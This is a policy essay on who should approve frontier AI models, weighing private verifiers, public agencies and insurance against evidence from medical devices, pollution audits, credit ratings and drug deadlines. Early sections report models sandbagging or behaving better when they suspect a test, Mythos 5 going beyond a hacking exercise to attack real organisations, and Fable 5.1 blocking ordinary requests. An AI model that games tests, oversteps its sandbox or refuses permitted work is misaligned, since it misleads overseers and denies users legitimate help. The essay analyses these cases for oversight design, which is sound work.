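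Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break a model's safeguards and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A million similar attempts by the public could therefore produce up to about 3,000 successes. Attackers also copy one another, so one success may be enough. The bypass behind the June directive defeated safeguards that Anthropic and the government had tested for weeks.

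### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice Mythos 5.2 made. In 96% of runs of a pre-release test, AISI found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

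These rates don't show how far a reviewer should discount a good result. The reviewer also needs to know whether the suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, and by how much, and cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither. Even the 96% rate is no reason to discount the result if Mythos 5.2 acts the same way whatever it suspects. But if it behaves much better when it suspects a test, a clean record in those runs is weak evidence about real use.

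The problem affects tests of ability as well as tests of behaviour. Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report, summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models could "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities. A model might do this because a person instructed it to, or to improve its chances of deployment. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts to make them more convincing, but it admits that models may notice tests more often than its researchers can detect.

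An accident in July 2026 showed how hard these results are to interpret. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software other people rely on.

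Believing that its targets were part of the exercise does not fully excuse the model's behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often did reason this way, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation, so a developer shouldn't be allowed to discard an alarming result because the test looked fake.

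According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. If two organisations with this much access can't agree, an approving body with the same results would have to guess which explanation is right.

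### Alarms that overstate the danger

Tests can also make a safe model look dangerous. In early December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also let them reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

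AISI nonetheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. This is consistent with the caveats. The result probably understates what the models could do with better tools and a bigger budget, but it overstates what a member of the public could do to a well-defended company with the released product. A reviewer who used the score to judge that public risk could easily hold back a model that was safe enough to deploy.

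Biology tests have the same problem. Anthropic asked teams to work on a scenario involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Mythos 5.2 saved people a great deal of time on plans that probably wouldn't have worked. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, which on its own sounds like grounds for refusal. But thezvi also quotes the graders' finding that no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

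A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top. It may once have been a sensible trigger for stricter review, but once saturated it triggers that review for every new frontier model, including the safe ones. thezvi describes ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, as essentially saturated, and complains that Anthropic doesn't say what results would have moved Mythos 5.2 into its next risk class for hacking or biology. Writing harder tests helps only for a while. The test Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

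Even a clear numerical threshold may not show whether a company has crossed it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's own AI research. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and argues that Anthropic couldn't rule out having crossed the threshold. That seems right, though the figures don't prove that it had, and changing the reviewer would not have narrowed the interval. Anthropic declared the threshold met the day after it released Mythos 5.2, based on what it expected from future models.

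Tests without the deployed safeguards help a reviewer judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what staff could do with a helpful-only version, but they are a poor guide to how a hosted product behaves. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own website, the site's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A reviewer should ask for results with and without safeguards and say which results it based its decision on.

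### The uses an audit never reaches

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, states a limit that applies to any auditor. Regret here means how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision available to somebody who knew everything. If an audit never reaches a share r of real use, worst-case regret is at least r/2, however precise the audit is elsewhere. An audit that misses a tenth of real use therefore has a worst-case regret of at least 0.05, on a scale where 1 means failing at every task.

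A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose the model either always fails or never fails in the part nobody examined, so the audit results are the same either way. Approving the model could mean a loss of r if it always fails there, and refusing it could mean a loss of about r if it never does. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin expects to lose half of r in either case. Running the existing tests another thousand times doesn't change this, because none of them covers the unexamined part.

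The result is a logical argument about simplified deployments, and the paper's experiments are simulations with no actual AI model. The result also treats every failure as equally harmful, which is a serious limitation for frontier AI. One conversation in ten million could matter more than all the rest if it helps somebody make a pathogen. A reviewer would do better to estimate the share of possible harm its tests have missed, though that is much harder to measure than a share of use.

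### Who is best placed to see past the tests

An agency with classified knowledge can better judge what a test score means. If it knows a hostile group already has a certain hacking tool, it can tell that a model offering the same help adds little danger. It may also know of a planned attack that makes a modest ability more worrying than it looks. But intelligence about attackers doesn't show what a new model can do, or whether the model is hiding something.

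Other reviewers could also have some of this knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group with security clearances, inside the intelligence services, that would use threat information to refine the tests but would not write them. Findings would be split into public ratings, confidential results for the developer, and classified details.

An auditor with deep access can deal with more of the problems directly. It can check which copy of the model the testers used, how large a budget they allowed, and how many failed tests the developer left out. It can also ask staff whether training might have taught the model to spot tests. An audit at the lowest assurance level, which relies heavily on the company's own account, would miss most of this. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside testers currently get access at the company's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure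 agreements.

A process reviewer who watches over time can catch what no test before launch could show, such as a new jailbreak or an ability that came with a customer's software. deVadoss suggests a way to do this that also deals with test awareness. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of real tasks in advance, locks in the choice, and judges the results afterwards. A model can't behave better for the audit if it can't tell which tasks are in the sample. The method needs an independent judge of the results. It also works only on a model already in use, so it can't support the first decision to deploy.

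The auditor with deep access probably copes best before launch, but only if it keeps watching afterwards. Its advantage comes more from access and time than from being private. A public agency with the same rights and equally good staff could do the same work, and it would also have the classified knowledge.

### Learning from release

Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that developers can't work out which safeguards are good without large-scale use by real people. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he compares this to cybersecurity, which nobody could have invented when software was new. On this view, a long review before launch delays the evidence that reviewers need.

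Anthropic's experience gives him some support. Fable 5.1 blocked ordinary requests. In one case it treated logging in to a cloud server as high-risk, although Fable itself had set up the account, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. But wide release is much better at exposing safeguards that are too strict than ones that are too weak, because users complain when a model refuses a harmless request, while someone who gets help with an attack keeps quiet. If the weakness concerns pathogens, it could be discovered too late to prevent harm.

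Staged release can supply some of the same evidence at lower risk. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wider internal use, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that control should depend more on staged deployment, live data and repeated authorisation than on tests before launch.

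In the next stage, outside partners used the model to look for software flaws. Some of them reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). At the consultancy Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. The partners counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how severe they were or how many have been fixed. Still, these results are better evidence about S, the loss from holding a model back, than any benchmark could provide. Anthropic had a public version with stronger safeguards ready in less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

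The partner stage was much less informative about those safeguards. The partners weren't using the public version, and vetted defenders have little reason to attack its safeguards. A stage meant to test safeguards would have to include them, and admit ordinary users and paid attackers as well as trusted organisations. It would also have to be large, because a reviewer would need to see about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 gets through. A hundred partner organisations might never produce that many attempts, but a few per cent of a popular model's users could. Staging works only while the developer hosts the model, because a developer that releases the weights in the first stage can't take them back.

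## Whether private certifiers let more danger through than public agencies

A reviewer can run good tests and still give a misleading account of the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire and pay their own IVOs, which would give the IVOs a financial reason to be lenient. A public agency doesn't lose income when it refuses approval, though politicians can pressure it. Nobody can yet compare private and public certifiers for frontier AI, but other industries have used both for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

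### Medical devices in Europe and America

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell a new heart valve or artificial hip. In Europe, the manufacturer chooses and pays one of several competing organisations called notified bodies. Once that body certifies the device, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the European Union. Schönfelder, Melvin and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming medical device regulation in Europe*, count about 53 notified bodies.

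Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe's notified bodies had certified between 2005 and 2010, searching public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016. Of the 232 devices that Europe approved first, including 103 that the FDA had not approved at all, 62 (27%) had an alert or recall, compared with 11 (14%) of the 77 that the FDA approved first. After adjusting for differences such as device type and company size, the researchers estimated that the risk for Europe-first devices was 2.9 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because so few of the FDA-first devices had an alert or recall.

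This is a large gap, but the two systems differed in more than who made the decision. European law required a device to perform as intended and be likely to be safe. American law also required high-risk devices to be effective, which companies usually had to show in clinical trials, according to TechNewsLit (2016). Even an honest notified body would therefore have certified some devices that the FDA would have refused. Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016) reported that the researchers also linked the extra risk to companies launching products in Europe at an earlier stage of development. The study is good evidence that the European system let more danger through, but it can't show how much of the difference came from private certifiers and how much from the lower standard.

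Recalls are also an imperfect measure of a reviewer's strictness. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review had 2.7 times the recall risk of those that had taken an easier route, open to devices similar to ones already on sale. This is probably because the riskiest devices get the strictest review. European records, by contrast, probably omit some failures. According to the review article *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, British researchers asked the manufacturers of 192 recalled or withdrawn devices for details, including which body had approved them, and only four supplied the information.

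European patients did get access sooner. Among devices both systems approved, the median gap was 36.3 months for those needing a new approval through the FDA's strictest route, but only one month for those on the easier route, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. But Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors hardly used devices without trial results, and that sales rose only after the results came out. Early certification can therefore put a product on the market without getting it to many patients if doctors don't trust the certificate.

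In 2017 Europe adopted stricter rules that kept the notified bodies but required better clinical evidence and closer supervision. Officials then repeatedly extended the deadlines, partly to let the notified bodies catch up, as RAPS reported. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an evaluation attributed unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays for patients to the new framework. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the framework.

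The tighter rules haven't made the certifiers reliably strict either. Schönfelder and colleagues report that panels of clinical experts found serious flaws in evidence that notified bodies had accepted, including poor study designs and samples that were too small. The devices all reached the market anyway. Notified bodies also reach different conclusions about similar products, and no public database records their past decisions. Schönfelder and colleagues want a central European authority to set strategy and oversee the system, but they don't treat the FDA as a safe model, citing recent layoffs of experts, rushed reviews and political interference in decisions about particular products.

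### The pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat isolates the certifier's incentives much better, because the legal standard was the same for everyone. Since 1996, a court order has required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. The court introduced the audits because the board's own inspections seemed to be failing.

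The court had also foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit team had to renew its certification every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed false reports. These safeguards achieved very little. A proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), so some auditors probably took no readings.

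Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, and they moved about half of them, chosen at random, to new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover real measurements.
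- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not compete for the audits they were checking.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on plants assigned to them than on plants that had hired them. The difference therefore came from the incentives, not the auditors' character or skill. This is the best available evidence that private certifiers don't have to be lax.

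Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around the average). Nearly all the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest audits improved behaviour only where the plant expected the regulator to act on them, which is a bad sign for any scheme that lets a developer reject its auditor's advice without penalty.

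Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. Reported pollution jumped at the assigned plants when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat checks give an auditor little reason to be strict if plants can still choose whom to hire, since a reputation for leniency brings in clients. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. A legislature that copied only the cheapest change couldn't be sure from this experiment that it would work alone.

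### Credit ratings before 2008

Critics of private AI auditors often point to the credit-rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, the banks that turned mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. If an agency was too strict, a bank could go to a competitor. The agencies gave their top rating to many securities whose prices later collapsed.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. In one, a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

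But payment explains only part of the failure. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig tracked payments on American mortgage securities issued without government backing up to 2008. By the end of 2013, those with the top rating had lost 2.3% on average, a modest loss compared with what the panic prices of 2008 implied, although the more complex securities built from lower-rated pieces did far worse. The rating agencies had also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once, as had many investors risking their own money. An agency with no conflict of interest would have made the same mistake using the same model. Changing who pays the auditor corrects a bias, but it doesn't help the auditor spot a danger that the whole profession has missed.

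The aftermath also shows how hard it is to change who chooses the rating agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, much as Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to plants. The final law had the Securities and Exchange Commission study the idea first, and the Commission never created the board. In their 2013 paper, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

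### Where governments do the auditing themselves

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for airworthiness, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio equipment and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an industry had a few large firms, the risks were severe and uncertain, safety was expensive to verify, and auditors needed sensitive information. Private auditors did most of the auditing for radio equipment and company accounts, where there are too many products or firms for an agency to examine each one and a mistake does less harm. Stein and colleagues would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised, and frontier AI meets neither condition.

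They would divide the work on AI. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would test models for critical risks, especially when testing requires access to a model's inner workings or the results could help an attacker. Private auditors under public supervision would examine governance and security, and run standard tests that need only ordinary access. On this view, the FRONTIER Act is right to have IVOs review a company's framework and governance, but the government should run the most sensitive model tests itself.

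They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditing staff for that, many of them technical specialists. CAISI's reported $10 million a year would pay for about 50 people at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

The study describes what governments do and doesn't measure whether it works. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA left most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their staffing figure is rough, because they scaled it from other industries by revenue. Still, governments have seldom let companies pick the auditor for their most dangerous products, and anyone proposing to do so for AI should have a good reason.

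### Selecting, paying and checking an IVO

The cases differ on three points that a legislature can control.

| | Who selects the certifier | Who pays it | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| European medical devices | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | National authorities |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The pollution board, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central fund | Engineering colleges, by repeating 20% of readings |
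| Credit ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | The Securities and Exchange Commission, with limited powers |
| IVOs under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | The Under Secretary, who grants and revokes licences |

In the first two columns, the FRONTIER Act resembles the arrangements with poor records. It is stronger in the third because it has a strict rule on revoking licences, but that rule applies only after someone finds a failure.

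Assigning IVOs to companies at random would be better than letting an official choose, because it would stop the administration from sending a lenient IVO to a company it favoured and a harsh one to a company it was quarrelling with. Each assignment could last several years, so that the IVO had time to learn how the company works. Under a proposal published in Tech Policy Press, a fund run by an independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors of general-purpose AI.

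Repeat checks may be the easiest part to copy. A public team could take an unannounced sample of an IVO's tests and rerun them on a saved copy of the same model. Unlike a factory's emissions, a saved copy doesn't change between visits, although it may answer differently each time. CAISI could do this with far fewer people than it would need to run every test itself. An IVO's opinion of a company's governance would be much harder to check this way, because two careful reviewers can read the same interviews differently.

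Copying the accuracy bonus would be riskier. Auditors in Gujarat were considered accurate if they agreed with the engineering colleges, and everyone knew how to measure sulphur dioxide. If IVOs earned more for agreeing with CAISI, they would have a reason to copy its methods and would then miss the same problems. It would be safer to pay them a bonus for finding a problem that CAISI had missed and could then confirm.

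### Insurance instead of a hired referee

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, doesn't think conflict-of-interest rules can fix the IVO model. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that competition pushes certifiers towards leniency whenever the company under review chooses among them. Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would have to pay for the damage if it underestimated the danger, and would lose the client to a cheaper rival if it exaggerated the danger. It could hire the same experts as an IVO and refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a problem. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

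If the law banned deployment without insurance, insurers would become approving bodies. A developer could still approach several of them, but an insurer that approved deployments too easily would risk its own capital.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the American company whose UL mark appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which are still rigorous. Weil attributes this to customers wanting toasters that won't burn their own houses down. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product, so customers will put less pressure on a developer to hire a strict auditor.

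IVO supporters have two replies. The first is that licences can be revoked and roles are kept separate. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three different organisations. But Gujarat also separated these roles and could decertify its auditors, and 29% of the audits were still false.

The second reply is that professional rules can control conflicts of interest, as they do in accounting. Companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, but an auditor can't hold a stake in a client, and since 2002 an oversight board has inspected the audit firms. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls for similar rules on independence, accreditation and liability. It concedes that AI assurance has no equivalent yet, and that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might evaluate. Rules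 like these work well against other financial ties, such as shares and consulting contracts, but the client still pays the auditor. Accounting also relies on lawsuits against careless auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would largely protect IVOs from such lawsuits.

On licence revocation, Weil replies that a government with enough expertise to police the IVOs would have much less reason to use them. This goes too far, because checking a fifth of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment, takes fewer experts than doing all of it. Weil's own plan also needs public experts, because it keeps public oversight for the extreme risks that insurance can't price.

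### Losses too large to insure

Those extreme risks are the main reason for having an approving body. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion to pay claims can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. Competition would push the premium for this risk towards that figure, which is 1% of the expected damage. Weil accepts this limit and says that for such catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. To compensate, Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

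Current insurance cover is far below even $10 billion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that OpenAI has roughly $300 million of cover, less than a third of the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophic incident. Specialist AI policies for ordinary businesses cover at most $25 million to $50 million. Most of the industry is moving away from AI risk, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies.

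According to CSIS, insurers don't know how large the worst loss could be or how often losses will occur, and they can't see how a customer uses and controls its AI. CSIS adds that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, so insurers couldn't rely on spreading risk across unrelated customers. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and charged more because of the uncertainty. That is a fair answer for moderate harms, but insurers know in advance how much a failed satellite would cost, and they don't know this for the worst AI failures.

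Governments could increase the amount of loss that is covered. American law makes every nuclear operator contribute after an accident at any reactor, and Weil suggests a similar rule for frontier developers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that shared liability would give each company a reason to monitor its rivals and share safety technology with them. A public backstop could cover larger losses, as the federal terrorism insurance programme does, with a cap of $100 billion a year. But Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, or 160 times that cap. A backstop also moves the loss to taxpayers, which weakens the insurer's reason to be careful.

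Insurance would probably work better alongside IVOs than in place of them. CSIS recommends licensing IVOs because insurers can't set a price until somebody has verified a customer's controls, and Fortune (2026) carried a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act. An insurer that hired the IVO would have good reason to want an honest report on thefts, break-ins and other moderate harms. Many precautions against those harms, such as better containment during tests, also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. But neither the insurer's money nor the developer's fee gives the IVO enough reason to be strict about dangers that only a catastrophe would reveal, so the government would still have to check.

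### Few developers and rare disasters

Hwang and colleagues needed 309 devices and more than five years of records to find a difference in failure rates. If a public agency and private certifiers had each approved 40 frontier models, and the same failure rates applied, about six of the agency's models and 11 of the certifiers' would fail, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI catastrophes should be much rarer than device recalls, so comparing outcomes might never show which kind of reviewer was laxer.

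An IVO, like an industry-funded standards body, would also depend heavily on each developer. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants, but an IVO with two frontier developers as clients would lose about half its income if one left. The pressure to please a client could therefore be stronger than it was in Gujarat. But a federal office overseeing five or ten developers could read every audit report in full, while Gujarat's pollution board, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, barely read the reports it received.

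An AI regulator could also measure laxity without waiting for a disaster. Duflo and colleagues found their 29% by comparing two sets of readings, without counting the people whom pollution had made ill. From the first year, the regulator could publish how often a repeat test contradicted an IVO's favourable finding. This figure would expose an IVO that was hiding bad results, but not a danger that both sets of tests had missed.

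## How much time a review can take

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 153 days later. A 30-day review that began only when Fable 5 was finished would have taken about a fifth of that time. Fable 5.1 came out in between, so reviewing every version would have taken a larger share. OpenAI moved about as fast, going from GPT-5.6 in July to GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, with GPT-6 Astra between them. A month's wait hardly matters to an airliner's manufacturer, because the plane can sell for decades after its approval, but a frontier model may have only a few months before something better replaces it.

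### What waiting costs

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that developers recover a significant part of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay shortens the most profitable period. Ball adds that developers are building data centres for a worldwide market, and couldn't pay for them by serving only the hundred or so companies that the government allows.

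How much a delay matters depends on whether rivals also have to wait. If every developer waits the same 30 days, each model and the one that overtakes it both arrive a month late, so the selling period stays the same length. The developer still has to finance its training costs for another month, and a foreign rival that skips the review gains ground. A delay does more damage when it affects only one developer. Users lost access to Fable 5 for 19 of the 153 days before Fable 5.2, about 12%, while OpenAI kept selling its models. A developer might reasonably prefer a fixed 30-day wait to one that is shorter on average but could suddenly become much longer.

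The public also loses from a delay. Anthropic's partners reported 129,000 software flaws between April and July, more than 1,000 a day. Another month without the model could have left tens of thousands of them undiscovered, and attackers might have found some using other tools. But those partners had the model before the public did, so early access for defenders prevents much of this harm, though a small hospital without early access still has to wait. Sexton, who wants compulsory review, would give defenders of critical infrastructure the first access. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against compulsory approval, also treats early access for defenders as reasonable.

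### Lives lost to slow drug approval

The essay's main evidence is the FDA's record. Until 1962, according to Peltzman (1973), the agency had at most 180 days to refuse a new drug. Congress then required proof of effectiveness. *Deadly Overcaution*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, reports that the average review grew from seven months in 1962 to 30 months in 1967.

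Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated the deaths from such delays. Gieringer started with the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 from conditions that drugs treat, such as stroke and high blood pressure, then asked medical experts how much of the fall was due to new drugs. The estimate assumed that a year's delay in approval would postpone all the benefits by a year. Approval times for important drugs averaged between 8 and 19 months in the early 1980s, which gave an estimate of 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade.

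The top of that range is nearly six times the bottom, and Gieringer calls most of the inputs "best guess" estimates. The assumption about delay is also doubtful, because doctors made little use of the first blood-pressure drugs for more than a decade, until public education campaigns took off. Approving those drugs a year earlier might have saved few people. The calculation also counts the whole review as delay, as if the FDA could have approved good drugs instantly without approving more bad ones.

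In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a heart drug of the class called beta blockers, for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a study had shown that it worked. The agency expected timolol to save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, and Gieringer calculates from this that about 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of the seven-month delay. However, a country that approves new drugs early gets harmful ones as well as useful ones. Gieringer's table of drug accidents includes practolol, another beta blocker, with about 1,000 casualties in Britain between 1969 and 1975.

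In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review deadlines. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

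The gain is estimated economic benefits converted into health, not a count of patients who lived longer. The loss leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale. But those injuries would have to be several times the upper bound on the rest of the loss to cancel the gain, so the faster reviews probably did more good than harm.

The essay goes too far when it compares the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts. Research and trials take up most of those years, and the FDA's review is a small part of them. The drug evidence better supports the narrower point that delay can cause deaths. An AI regulator could at least estimate the harm from delay by asking early users what they had fixed with a model during its review.

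### Deadlines and rushed decisions

A firm deadline might speed up slow reviews. Under a 1992 law, the FDA aimed to decide on especially important drugs within six months and on ordinary ones within 12. After 1997, the target for ordinary drugs was 10 months. The FDA had to meet its targets for 90% of applications or risk losing fees that paid for its staff.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials said they couldn't reproduce the figures. One of them, Douglas Throckmorton, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the comparison group would be small and unusual.

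Carpenter admitted missing four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results:

| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, March 2008 figures | 14% | 3% |
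| Severe safety problems, revised July 2008 | 15% (of 88 drugs) | 5% (of 226 drugs) |

The correction reduced the ratio to three, from nearly five. In the revised data, only 28% of the drugs fall near the deadline. That is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" and suggests that the two sides classified approvals differently.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) gave a fuller analysis, first showing that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. For important drugs, a pending application was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, a jump that didn't exist before the deadlines. When the target for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the surge in approvals moved with it.

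Carpenter and colleagues then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for the others, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32. They suspect that the harm came from hurried work at the end of the review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. They acknowledge that hidden differences between the drugs could explain part of the result, and that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm.

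FDA staff also disputed this study. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say in *Time Enough for Safety* that it left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear data errors. In their own analysis, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Their criticisms may still be right even though Nardinelli was an FDA economist and the agency's reputation was at stake.

Deadlines may lead regulators to rush approvals even when no law sets them. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. In the American and European data, drugs approved in such surges had more reported side effects, including deaths. These drugs did not look more complex than others,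 and American companies did not seem to time their applications for a December decision. Reports of side effects are a rough measure, since popular drugs attract more of them. The study also can't show whether patients were worse off overall, because a regulator that is normally too cautious might do better when it hurries.

This evidence doesn't settle the argument over the FDA's formal deadlines, but it is enough reason to expect that an AI agency with 30 days would make many of its decisions on days 28 to 30, and that some of those would be worse as a result. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs from busy periods get a second review before final approval. For hosted models, the agency could do something similar with less work by letting a late approval stand and automatically rechecking the model during its first weeks in use, while it can still be recalled.

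### When the clock starts and who can stop it

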